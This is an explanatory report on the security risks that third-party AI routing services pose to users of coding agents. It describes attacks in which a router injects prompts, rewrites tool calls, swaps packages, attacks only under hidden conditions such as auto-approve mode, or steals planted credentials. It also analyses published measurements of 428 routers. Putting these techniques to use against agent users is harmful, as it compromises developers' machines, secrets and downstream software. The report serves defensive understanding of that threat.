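# Security Risks of Third-Party AI Routing Services for Users of AI Agents

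## What AI routing services are and why agents use them

An AI routing service, or router, passes requests and replies between a program that uses a language model and the company that runs the model. Through one account, a customer of a large router can use hundreds of models from dozens of companies. However, whoever controls the router can read and change everything that passes through it. This is mostly a privacy risk for people who only chat with a model, but it becomes a computer security risk for people who use an agent, a program that carries out a model's replies as actions on the user's own machine. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 routers and found nine that inserted malicious code into replies.

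### Agents, tool calls and providers

A language model by itself only produces text and cannot open a file or start a program. An agent adds that ability by giving the model tools, such as a file editor or a command line (a window for typing instructions to the operating system), and running the model in a loop. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent tells the model which tools it may use, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and includes the result in the next request to the model. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work this way to search a project's files, edit the source code, run the tests and revise their plan based on the results.

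A tool call is the structured part of a model's reply that tells the agent which tool to run and with what input. It often comes with ordinary prose. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the prose and the tool call as separate components, because the developer reads the prose while the agent acts on the tool call. The two don't have to match, so the prose can say the next step is to run a test while the tool call makes the agent do something else.

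The provider is the company that runs the model and produces the original reply, for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If a model's maker has published it for anyone to run, several companies may provide it. Programs reach a provider through its API (application programming interface), a channel for software rather than for people typing into a web page. A program identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string. The provider usually charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

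### One request from start to finish

Suppose an automated test in a software project fails, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reaches its model through a router. If everything works correctly, the exchange goes as follows.

1. The agent puts together a request. Besides the developer's sentence, it holds the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the name of the chosen model and often some of the project's files. The agent sends all of this to the router, with a key that the router's operator issued to the developer.
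2. The router checks that key, selects one of the provider accounts that its operator manages, attaches the key for that account and forwards the request to the provider.
3. The provider runs the model. The reply consists of a sentence of explanation and a tool call to run the failing test from the command line.
4. The router passes the reply back to the agent and records how many tokens the exchange used, so that the operator can charge for them.
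5. The agent runs the test on the developer's computer.
6. The agent sends the test's output, an error message, back along the same path in a new request. The model answers with another tool call, this time to open the file that caused the error, then with one to correct a line in it, then with one to run the test again. The loop stops when the test passes.

Each new request repeats what came before, because the model keeps no memory between requests. By the end, the router has handled the source file, the error messages and every command.

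The command in step 5 runs with the developer's own permissions, as Xie and colleagues note of tool calls that coding agents execute. Unless the developer has set limits, it can read any file and install any software that the developer can. The operating system treats a command from a model's reply the same as one that a person typed.

Because of step 2, the provider no longer knows who its user is. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) examined five open-source gateways and found that none tied each customer to a separate provider key by default. Requests from many customers can therefore reach the provider under one account, and the provider has to treat them as coming from one customer.

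### Why the router can read the text

The connections in this example use transport layer security (TLS), the same encryption that protects a visit to a bank's website. TLS prevents anyone on the network between the two ends of a connection from reading the data. The router is one of these ends, so the encryption does not run unbroken from the developer to the provider. The agent's connection stops at the router, which decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The reply goes through the same process in reverse. The router therefore holds the prompts, the replies and every tool's input and output as readable text.

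This is how such software normally works, and some of the router's useful functions depend on it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a router may convert a request from one provider's format to another's, store replies for reuse, or switch to a substitute model that the user has accepted. A difference between what the provider sent and what the agent received therefore does not prove tampering.

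The user authorises this access by entering the router's address in the agent's settings in place of the provider's. Fu and colleagues contrast this with a conventional network attack, in which an eavesdropper must defeat the encryption. Routers are convenient because the user only has to change this one setting and the agent itself needs no modification, but changing it is also the entire security decision. After that, the agent cannot tell from the outside whether the router returned the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

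### Aggregators, gateways and relays

Routers differ in who runs them and how they pay for the models. An aggregator is an established commercial router that offers many providers' models through one account. The best known is OpenRouter (2026), which describes itself as the first and largest model marketplace and agreed in August 2026 to join the payments company Stripe. It has a growing number of competitors, including the startup TrustedRouter (Capelouto, *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*, October 2026).

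A gateway is router software that an organisation runs for itself. LiteLLM and New API are widely used examples. A company can put its own provider accounts behind one internal address, give each team a key and a quota, and see who spends what. The operator and the users belong to the same organisation, so the main worry is a software flaw or a break-in rather than a dishonest operator.

A relay, which Chinese developers call a "transfer station", resells access to models, usually at a steep discount and often without the provider's permission. Qian acknowledges in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that relays sound functionally identical to aggregators such as OpenRouter, but says the two differ greatly in legal standing and trustworthiness. According to Qian, aggregators charge standard rates under agreements with providers, while relays exist to get around the providers' restrictions.

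In practice, these categories overlap. Relays often run on the same open-source software that companies use for their own gateways, so customers can't learn anything about the seller from the software. Researchers also use the terms differently. Wu and colleagues use "relay" for any third-party routing service. Of the 20 they studied, ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. They did not choose the 20 at random, so the even split can't be generalized to the market, but it does show that such services sell more than discounts.

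A request can also pass through several routers in a chain. A company's gateway may forward requests to an aggregator, and a small relay may buy its access wholesale from a larger one. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, a news report on work by Liu and colleagues, explains that each router in the chain can read the text, and that users typically configure only the first router and cannot see the rest of the path. Checking the first router's reputation therefore leaves the others unchecked. Wu and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to tell from a faulty reply which intermediary caused the fault.

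### Why people use them

The most common reason is convenience. Without a router, a developer who wants to try models from five providers needs five accounts, five keys and five bills, and has to adapt the software to each provider's format. With a router, the developer can switch models by changing a name in a setting. Businesses also want to avoid depending on a single model maker, and Capelouto says the new routing companies aim to provide that independence and lower costs.

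Agents also use routers for reliability, because a router can send a request to another provider when one has an outage (failover). OpenRouter says that, for each model, it prioritises providers that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. Among these, it favours cheaper ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, so a provider charging half as much as another gets about four times as many requests. If every provider of the chosen model fails, OpenRouter can switch to a different model, but only if the customer has listed one in advance. The *Router* page of LiteLLM's gateway documentation describes similar functions for an organisation's own accounts, including retries, time limits and "cooldowns" for connections that keep failing.

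Routing services also give access to people who cannot buy from a provider directly because it does not sell in their region or accept their means of payment. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in mainland China, and Qian lists its barriers there. Registration requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate, and in April 2026 it began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie. A relay with a server abroad removes all of these obstacles for the customer, who pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The customer may have an innocent reason for wanting to use the model, even though the arrangement gets around the provider's rules.

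### How widely people use them

The available figures cover downloads, installations and software projects, not the number of people who send agent traffic through a router. In July 2026 Fu and colleagues reported that LiteLLM had more than 240 million downloads ("pulls") from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, and that New API had 1.25 million. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so these totals far exceed the number of working installations. Xie and colleagues report that the most widely deployed open-source router template has tens of thousands of installations. Sun and colleagues found 29 open-source relays and gateways in a systematic search.

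Fu and colleagues report that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. By early September 2026, its home page listed more than 500 models, more than 80 providers and over 10 million users. In August the company said it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts October's total at 790 trillion tokens, nearly 25 times January's. Keys that OpenRouter classifies as belonging to agents produced 76% of October's tokens, up from 8% a year earlier.

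These numbers are large for one company, but not for the industry. Sun and colleagues cite an independent estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the tokens language models process worldwide, at a time when its volume was lower. The change in the kind of traffic matters more for security than the amount. A year ago, most of OpenRouter's traffic was text for people or simple programs, but most of it now comes from software that can act on the replies.

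### The relay market

Relays publish no comparable statistics, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from people who have followed the trade's forums and price lists. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), published in June on Vectoral's website, is the most detailed account of how the trade is structured. Lenhard works against token fraud and first encountered it as an engineer on an AI gateway that was constantly abused. Lenhard therefore knows the trade but also has a reason to dwell on its criminal side.

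Lenhard describes a market in four layers. At the top, merchants sell bulk-registered accounts and virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Below them, account pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts behind a single address and replace the ones that providers shut down. Relays buy access from the pools and resell it at retail, with Chinese-language billing and customer support, competing on price. The buyers at the bottom are individual developers, startups, software companies, and some larger firms that use a model's replies to train their own models. Many operators run both a pool and a relay.

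The discounts are very large. Of the 49 relays whose prices Lenhard tracked, the cheapest had a median price 97.8% below the official one, and the tenth cheapest was 94.1% below. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, which is about 0.13 yuan, or roughly two cents, per dollar of usage. Lenhard's page gives this as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which appears to be a slip. Qian, relying on informal conversations and desk research, reports smaller discounts, with a usual price of one yuan per dollar of usage and a general range of 70 to 90% below official prices. The two accounts are compatible, because Lenhard's top ten are the relays with the largest discounts.

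No honest wholesaler could sell at two cents on the dollar unless its own supply were unusually cheap. Both authors trace part of the supply to free trial credit claimed through large numbers of accounts. Qian adds resold unused quotas, corporate and educational discounts, and flat-rate subscriptions that operators divide among many customers. Some accounts use stolen cards, though Qian says their share is hard to verify. Operators may also make up the difference by substituting a cheaper model or selling logs of customers' work.

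Almost every relay that Lenhard examined runs on New API or on One API, the older project from which New API derives. Lenhard calls both neutral, legitimate tools that plenty of companies use internally. The software developer Willison (2026), commenting on the investigation in July, agreed and added that the resale market seems to be mostly a Chinese phenomenon. Lenhard objects when operators load the software with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and sell the access against the providers' terms.

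Buyers have little information for choosing among these sellers. Qian reports that community lists rank the prominent relays by price and uptime, while a larger number of small relays come and go. Buyers cannot tell from price or uptime whether an operator reads or alters what passes through its relay.

### Auto-approve mode

Many coding agents can ask the user to confirm a tool call before running it. In auto-approve mode, they run tool calls without asking each time. Developers sometimes call the most permissive version "YOLO mode", for "you only live once".

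The failing test shows why high autonomy is attractive. A developer who confirms every step has to approve running the test, then the edit, then running the test again, and a larger job can involve hundreds of such steps over several hours. Developers hand work to an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime. Fu and colleagues likewise explain that people choose high autonomy because it reduces interaction and so delivers the productivity they wanted from the agent. Confirmation also protects users less than it seems to if they have stopped paying attention. In July 2025, a blogger writing as jqknono asked in *The Risks of AI Model-Relay Services* whether anyone really reads every step of a ten-hour session.

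Both Fu and colleagues and jqknono state that most users let their agents run without manual confirmation, but neither offers a count of their own. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoy routers, which outsiders found and began to use. Of the 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex that passed through them, 401 (91%) were already running without manual confirmation. People whose work ends up on a stranger's unprotected router are probably less careful than the average developer, so the figure is better evidence that the habit is common among users of cheap or free routers than that nine in ten of all developers share it.

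A developer in this mode types one sentence asking the agent to fix the failing test, then looks back when the test passes. Every command the agent runs in between comes through the router, and no one reads it before it runs.

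## What a router's position allows it to do

A router decrypts each reply and encrypts it again before sending it on, so its operator can change or replace the reply as well as read it. Every operator has this ability, including honest ones who don't use it.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes permission to read an agent's traffic from permission to choose what the agent executes. A user who enters a router's address means to grant only the first, because the router has to read a request to forward it. However, current agents have no way to let a router read traffic without also letting it rewrite that traffic.

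### Prompt injection and response rewriting

A dishonest router can reach the user's machine by changing what the model reads or by changing what the model wrote.

Changing what the model reads is a form of prompt injection. The term usually describes attacks by outsiders who hide instructions in a web page or document and wait for an agent to open it. A router can add instructions directly to the user's request, so it doesn't have to wait. If the model follows them, it writes a harmful reply, which the router delivers unchanged.

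In response rewriting, the model receives the real request and answers it properly, but the router alters the answer before it reaches the agent. For example, when a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the provider returns a tool call to run the test, and the router replaces it with a tool call that does something else. The provider's records would show a normal exchange, so an investigator would find no sign of the attack in them.

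Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions. The model may refuse, or mention them in its explanation. Developers train their models to resist such instructions, and some services also filter incoming text for them. Response rewriting avoids these obstacles because the request and the model's reply are both harmless, and the router adds the harmful part after the model has finished. As Luo and colleagues write, "Alignment constrains what the model generates, but the agent executes what it receives." Even if the model declines to make a tool call, the router can add one to its reply.

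A filter on the user's own computer is better placed because it receives the reply that the router delivered. However, Luo and colleagues note that such filters check whether a reply looks harmful without verifying where it came from. They have a fair chance of catching a crude change, but a much poorer chance of catching a single edited line that looks like ordinary code.

### An early warning

Well before researchers measured these two attacks, jqknono's *Attack Methods Against Model-Relay Services* (July 2025) distinguished a relay that alters the user's prompt from one that alters the model's reply, and called the altered reply more covert and dangerous. An altered reply can make the agent send private files straight to the attacker. The files never enter the conversation with the model, so the model's later answers look normal.

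In the post, jqknono argued from the design of relays and did not test any. The post's economic argument was that relays selling access to Claude in China depended on Anthropic keeping both its technical lead and its restrictions, so their operators had reason to take money quickly. According to jqknono, an operator offering low prices and free credit either didn't understand this, planned to disappear with customers' money, was diluting the model, or wanted customers' data. This gives a motive for cheating but is not evidence that any operator cheated, and the relay trade has lasted longer than the argument suggested. The technical part of the warning has more support. Nine months later, Liu and colleagues reported routers on the open market that altered replies.

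### The check that is missing

In a slightly simplified version of Fu and colleagues' notation, the provider produces a reply, *r*, and the router delivers a reply, *r'*, to the agent. On a direct connection, the agent receives *r* itself. With a router in between, *r'* is the same as *r* only if the router leaves the reply unchanged, and the agent cannot check whether it did.

Before running a tool call, the agent checks that the tool exists and that the input has the right form. An altered tool call passes these checks as long as it is well formed. To detect the change, the agent would need a copy of *r* or some proof of what *r* contained, and it has neither. The model's explanation is not a reliable substitute because it is also part of *r'*, so a router that changes the action can rewrite the explanation to match.

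Luo and colleagues call this the response-path integrity gap and attribute it to the way agents developed. On a direct connection, every reply came from the provider, so no one built a separate check of its origin. Agents kept trusting replies when routers came into use, even though that reason for trust no longer held. On this view, the gap exists even if every router behaves well. Vetting operators makes abuse less likely but doesn't help the agent detect abuse that does occur.

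The gap affects most popular agents. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 applications that people used most through OpenRouter. The question of whether users could choose their own connection to a model applied to 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted a user's own key or a custom address. These figures don't measure how many people send their traffic through a router they have no reason to trust.

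An exact comparison of *r* and *r'* would also be too strict, since honest routers convert formats. The agent needs to check whether the action is the same, and proposals for signed responses are meant to make that possible.

### Why encryption in transit does not help

Encrypting both of a router's connections does not guarantee that a reply arrives unaltered, though users may reasonably assume it does. *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), a proposed internet standard for signing web messages, explains that TLS protects a message against changes only within a single connection. When a message passes through several connections, TLS can't guarantee that it arrives as it was sent. One of the RFC's examples is an application behind a gateway that ends the encrypted connection, as a router also does.

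TLS proves that the agent has reached the router named in its settings, which stops an impostor from posing as the router, but it doesn't verify what the real router does with a reply. Stricter forms of TLS have the same limit. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of the study by Liu and colleagues, notes that an agent that accepts only one particular certificate still verifies only which router it is talking to.

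Luo and colleagues compare a router's position to the attacker's in the Dolev-Yao model, a 1983 framework for analysing security protocols. That attacker can intercept and replace any message. The standard remedy is for the two ends of the conversation to authenticate each other's messages, but model providers and agents don't currently do this for tool calls.

Encrypting everything from the agent to the provider would stop the tampering, but the router would no longer work, because it has to read at least the name of the requested model to know where to send the request.

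### Four classes of attack

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues named two core classes of attack: altering tool calls (AC-1) and stealing secrets (AC-2). They added two variants of AC-1 that are harder to catch, swapping software dependencies (AC-1.a) and misbehaving only under chosen conditions (AC-1.b).

A router can alter a tool call by keeping the tool and the format but changing what the tool will do. The model replies with an instruction to run the test, but the agent receives an instruction to run the attacker's program. Because the program runs with the developer's permissions, Xie and colleagues consider one altered command enough to give the attacker control of the machine. jqknono writes that an attacker could, for example, copy saved passwords, encrypt the project's files and demand a ransom, erase the project's history locally and on the shared server, or use the computer to mine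 cryptocurrency. The damage depends on what the agent's tools can reach, so an agent that can only search a set of documents exposes far less than a coding agent with a command line.

A router can also leave the test unchanged and alter the correction. The agent then writes a line that makes the test pass but opens a security hole. Luo and colleagues call the result false-green verification, after the green mark that many tools show beside a passing test. The developer sees a working fix and an accurate test result, because the test checks whether the feature works, not whether it is secure. The harm comes after release, when someone attacks the people who use the software. This may be worse for the developer than a hijacked laptop, since nothing goes wrong on the developer's own machine.

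A router can swap dependencies, the ready-made packages that most software relies on and that developers download from public registries. If the test fails because a package is missing and the model tells the agent to install it, the router can replace the package's name with that of a malicious one. The attacker has already published the malicious package in the same registry, perhaps under a name one letter away from the real one.

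Liu and colleagues treat this attack separately because it defeats a common precaution. Some users let their agents reach only the web domains on an allowlist, but the malicious package comes from the usual registry, which is on the list. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* concludes that the allowlist has to name permitted packages as well as sites.

*The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary on the study, points out that the package stays on the computer after the developer stops using the router. If the agent also adds it to the project's list of required packages, colleagues will install it on their machines and the finished product may carry it to customers. The developer then has to find and clean every copy.

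A router may attack only under chosen conditions, which changes when the harm occurs but adds no new kind of harm. Wu and colleagues assume that a router's behaviour may depend on the account, the prompt or whether the router detects that it is being tested. Our developer might therefore get a correct fix for the failing test and a week of good service before a session meets the operator's condition and the router alters a reply. By then, the developer may have moved more valuable work to the router. The attack is also hard to investigate, because the router may return an unaltered reply if the developer repeats the request.

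When a router silently steals secrets, it keeps a copy of what it reads and changes nothing, so *r'* equals *r*. An agent's requests can include source code and passwords from configuration files. If the failing test prints an error message that includes a database password, the router has the password as soon as the agent reports the error to the model. The agent still fixes the test correctly, so the developer finds out, if at all, only when a stranger uses the database or runs up charges on a cloud account.

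Safeguards against altered replies don't stop a router from reading secrets in the requests it receives. A developer who confirms every tool call will see only genuine ones, and by the time a reply can be proven authentic, the router already has the secret.

An attacker can also combine the four classes of attack. An altered tool call can make the agent open a private file unrelated to the test, and the agent may then send the file's contents back through the router. Xie and colleagues argue that all four classes depend on the router's access to readable text, so removing that access would stop them all. This would be better than building four separate defences, provided the router can still work without the access.

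The four classes leave out prompt injection by the router itself, substitution of a cheaper model, and overcharging. They also concern actions, while a dishonest router can just as easily alter text meant for a person. jqknono's examples are a download link that leads to a fraudulent site and advice that makes a computer less secure. These attacks work even on people who only chat with a model. Isolating the agent from the rest of the computer wouldn't help, because the person carries out the harmful step.

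### Why a few clean test requests prove little

A developer might try a router on harmless tasks before trusting it with real work. If the router alters one reply in a hundred at random, the chance that 30 test replies are all clean is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The developer would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered reply.

Tests can more easily catch a router that alters replies at random than one that alters them only under a specific condition. If the tests never meet that condition, running 3,000 of them reveals no more than running 30. Harmless trial tasks are likely to miss it because they differ from real work in ways a router can detect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own measurements, which used separate requests, could miss changes that occur only in longer conversations, or only when credentials are present or an agent is actually running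 tools.

Comparing a router's reply with the provider's direct reply to the same request is an unreliable way to detect tampering. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so a different tool call may be genuine. The comparison also can't detect theft of secrets, because theft doesn't change the reply.

A clean result may also stop being true, because the operator can change the software the next day or the router can start sending requests along a different path. One dishonest service anywhere in a chain of routers can corrupt the reply, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that the honest services that handle it afterwards can't detect the corruption.

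Finding that a tool call changed on the way back is much more informative than finding no change. It means something on the path altered the call, even if the tester can't tell which service was responsible.

### What the analysis assumes

The argument so far assumes an honest provider, sound agent software and working encryption on each connection. It holds even if the router's operator is honest, because an intruder who breaks into the router or an employee who misuses it has the same access to the traffic.

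A dishonest provider may send a harmful reply, *r*. Proving that the delivered reply, *r'*, equals *r* would then show only that the harmful reply arrived unchanged, and connecting directly to the provider wouldn't help. An honest provider can also produce a harmful reply if its model makes a serious mistake or follows instructions hidden in a web page. A harmful tool call that arrives through a router therefore doesn't prove that the router altered the reply.

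The router also chooses where to send each request, so a customer who asks for one company's model may receive a reply from another model, run by a company the customer has never heard of. The customer's reasons for trusting the original provider don't apply to that company.

If the agent software is malicious, the attacker is already on the user's computer and doesn't need to rewrite replies. The software could also skip any check of where a reply came from. This matters most when a relay offers its own version of an agent or its own installer. Luo and colleagues identify this weakness in their proposed defence, which uses a small program beside the agent to check each reply. If the relay also supplies that program, the user needs independent proof that it is genuine.

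## Measurements of 428 routers on the open market

Every router can alter replies and copy secrets, but the design alone doesn't show how many operators do it. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the first systematic count, based on 428 routers that anyone could buy or sign up for. According to *The Cost of Proxies*, they work at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses and at two cryptocurrency companies, Fuzzland and World Liberty Financial.

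### How the researchers chose and tested the routers

The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, and in online shops hosted by Shopify. They collected the other 400 routers, which were free, from public communities. According to *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild*, in the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, one source was GitHub, where programmers share code.

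Most of the 428 routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Most of the free ones used two open-source templates, Sub2API and New API. The trade extends beyond very small sellers, since a survey that Liu and colleagues cite found Taobao sellers with more than 30,000 repeat purchases.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes the test in four stages. The researchers first registered an account with each router and obtained a key. They then connected a coding agent to the router inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and gave the agent randomly selected jobs. They wrote some of the jobs themselves and took others from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks. These jobs lead a model to make tool calls common in ordinary development work, such as installing a package or changing a file.

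In the third stage, the sandbox ran every returned tool call and recorded network connections, changed files and unexpected programs. Finally, a separate analysis agent reviewed the flagged runs and classified each as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. To detect stolen secrets, they used canary credentials, which are keys planted so that any use reveals that someone has read them. Most of the results concern keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The researchers counted a router as having touched an AWS key only if the key passed through the router and AWS later recorded activity traceable to that key. They also planted the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of ether,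 the Ethereum network's currency.

These strict definitions exclude some misconduct. A router that inserted a vulnerability into the source code an agent was writing would apparently not count as injecting, because it would have changed neither a command nor a dependency. A router that stored a copied AWS key without using it would not be counted either.

### Results for paid and free routers

The table gives the number and percentage of routers in each group, with a 95% confidence interval for each percentage, calculated from the counts using the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method.

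| Behaviour | Paid routers (28 tested) | Free routers (400 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%; 0.1% to 18%) | 8 (2.0%; 0.9% to 3.9%) |
| Injected it only under certain conditions (also counted in the row above) | 0 (0%; 0% to 12%) | 2 (0.5%; 0.1% to 1.8%) |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 (0%; 0% to 12%) | 17 (4.3%; 2.5% to 6.7%) |
| Drained a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 (0%; 0% to 12%) | 1 (0.25%; under 0.1% to 1.4%) |

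The tests found no injection at 419 of the 428 routers (98%). The other nine changed what the agent was about to run or install. The drained wallet held less than $50 of the researchers' own money.

Two of the free routers altered replies only under certain conditions. One started only after the account had made a number of requests. The other did so only for certain kinds of project, and only when the session appeared to be in auto-approve mode. A developer who confirmed every tool call might have used the second router for months, seen only genuine calls and recommended it to colleagues who used auto-approve.

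The researchers found these two conditions because their tests happened to meet them. They acknowledge that other routers in the sample may have had conditions the tests never met, so the count of nine is a minimum for the routers tested.

### How precise the percentages are

A confidence interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For paid routers, the interval is so wide that the percentage is of little use to a buyer. If 18% of all such routers injected code, a random sample of 28 would still contain one or none about one time in 40, and if only one in a thousand did, the sample would contain at least one about as often.

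The result for free routers is more precise because the sample is 14 times as large. The data are consistent with a rate near 2% but not 10%.

The sample of 28 paid routers is too small to show that paid routers inject more often than free ones (3.6% against 2.0%) or that they leave credentials alone (no cases against 17). If paid routers injected at the free routers' rate of 2%, a sample of 28 would include at least one offender 43% of the time. If they also used planted AWS keys at the free routers' rate, a sample of that size would show no case about 30% of the time. The single paid offender is enough to support the conclusion Liu and colleagues draw from it, as quoted in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*: "Paid access improves service stability, but it does not prove tool-call integrity."

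The intervals also assume that the routers were sampled at random and behaved independently of one another. The researchers used the routers they could find, and one operator can run several under different names. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows, but the published counts are not enough to calculate how much larger.

### Why published totals differ

Later accounts of the study give several different totals. Fu and colleagues write that 18 routers abused credentials in transit. This matches the 17 that used AWS keys plus the one that drained the wallet, assuming that one was not also among the 17.

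Risky Bulletin reports 28 malicious routers, which matches the sum of the nine that injected code, the two that did so conditionally, and the 17 that used AWS keys. However, the two conditional routers are among the nine, so the newsletter appears to have counted them twice. The sum also omits the drained wallet.

Chaofan Shou, one of the researchers, wrote on X that 26 routers were injecting tool calls and stealing credentials, a total that equals nine plus 17. *AI agents in crypto expose a hidden router risk*, a news article, quotes the post but then states that the researchers documented 26 routers that injected malicious tool calls, nearly three times the true figure of nine.

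In the same post, Shou wrote that one router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. This would be by far the most serious loss anyone has linked to a dishonest router, but the study doesn't report it, and the only drained wallet in its results held less than $50. Shou may well know of such a case through work in the cryptocurrency business. Without the router's identity, the transaction or an account from the client, the claim is weaker evidence than the study's counts and shouldn't be added to them.

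The original version of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, written from the study's abstract, also contained an error. It stated that 17 of the 28 paid routers (61%) had touched planted AWS keys. The author corrected this in October after reading the full text, which puts all 17 among the free routers.

Between 18 and 27 different routers did at least one of these things. The total is 18 if every free router that injected code or drained the wallet also used an AWS key, and 27 if no router did more than one of the three. The separate counts are more useful than a total because using a stolen key and taking over a developer's computer call for different precautions.

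### What a used canary key proves

When someone uses a planted key, the key has certainly leaked, but it is less certain who leaked it. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that any router in a chain could have copied the key. An automated credential scanner, or an intruder in one of the systems along the path, could also produce the same activity at AWS. The same doubt applies to the drained wallet.

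So the 17 cases do not show that 17 operators stole keys, because a wholesaler further along may have taken them. Either way, a customer who sent a real AWS key through one of these routers would have lost it. Switching to a router with an honest operator would not help if the thief is a wholesaler that supplies both routers.

Injected tool calls have the same attribution problem, so the injection count is best read as the number of routers that delivered altered tool calls.

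The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on the study, *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), refers to "real cryptocurrency theft". Someone did take the money, but it belonged to the researchers, who had left it as bait. The entry summarises the study and adds no further evidence of harm to customers.

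### What happened to a leaked key

Liu and colleagues ran two further studies on how a router that doesn't alter replies can still expose its customers. In one, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent.

Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. The researchers could see this traffic, which included more than seven Codex sessions, and at least one session exposed several different credentials. A criminal could leak a key as an easy way to collect secrets from strangers who use it.

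The provider's records did not always show who had used the key. A router operator may have added it to a pool, an unrelated person may have used it directly, or the key may have entered a longer chain of relays. The study shows that other people's agent sessions can end up running on a leaked key, but not how many routers use leaked keys.

### Decoy routers that attracted real traffic

The other study used the weakly secured decoy routers, which ran relay software with known weaknesses on 20 web domains and gateways with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. The researchers interpreted these as a mixture of automated scanning and attempts by relays to reuse the decoys, so the total is not a reliable count of targeted attacks.

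Help Net Security reports that the decoys later became part of active routing paths, processed about 2 billion tokens and produced roughly 13 gigabytes of traffic. The traffic contained 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers, and 99 different credentials in readable form.

The number of projects suggests that many developers were affected, rather than a few heavy users. Most had probably chosen a different router, and their requests reached a decoy through it. The research team running the decoy kept only summary data and hashed fingerprints of the traffic, but an attacker with the same setup could have kept everything.

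An attacker could also have altered the replies. All 440 sessions offered a way to run commands on the developer's computer. In the 401 sessions in auto-approve mode, the researchers write, an attacker could have done this with a simple altered tool call, without waiting for special conditions.

Not every service in these paths can be considered honest, since somebody broke into the decoys or knowingly used access that belonged to others. However, a small relay that buys from a wholesaler may not know where the wholesaler gets its supply. Such a relay can handle each reply faithfully and still expose its customers to an attacker.

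*The Cost of Proxies* argues that the two studies reveal a worse problem than the nine routers that injected code. This is plausible, since one popular wholesaler can expose the customers of many relays. But the paper's reason, that the studies measure how likely a normal router is to be drawn in, is mistaken. The researchers didn't know how many relays could have used the leaked key or the decoys, or how many of those did, so they couldn't calculate a probability.

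Evidence from other decoys supports part of the finding, namely that attackers search for weak routers and try to break in. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Some of the attackers were looking for badly configured routers that would give them access to language models. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes attacks on decoys running LiteLLM. Only Liu and colleagues provide evidence on whether attackers then send other people's agent sessions through the routers they capture.

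### What the sample can show

Liu and colleagues studied cheap and free routers from places where sellers are often anonymous. *The Cost of Proxies* calls this a convenience sample from the group most likely to cause trouble. The researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services. They mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but did not test either, so the results provide no direct evidence about an established aggregator or a gateway a company runs for its own staff.

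Hidden conditions and strict definitions make the counts too low for the routers tested, but the choice of routers probably makes them too high for the whole market. Both biases make a headline such as "2% of AI routers are malicious" unjustified.

The study also counts routers rather than customers, so a free router with three users has the same weight as a relay with thousands of paying customers. A typical customer's risk would be lower than the reported percentages if the offenders were mostly obscure, and could be much higher if some were popular. The published counts don't show how popular the offenders were. They also describe the market before April 2026, and small relays come and go quickly.

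For people who pick free routers from public lists, though, the figures roughly reflect the risk they face. If a developer tries ten such routers, chosen at random from a market like the one in the sample, then at the observed rates there is about an 18% chance that at least one injects code and about a 35% chance that at least one leads to the use of an exposed AWS key. Developers who move to another free router each time one stops working add to their risk with every switch.

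Fu and colleagues also caution that the study counts bad routers without observing what happens to ordinary customers' agents. The sandbox ran every tool call it received, as an agent in auto-approve mode would. A developer who read and refused a suspicious command would have avoided that result. The counts measure how often routers delivered something harmful, but the resulting harm depends on the agent's settings.

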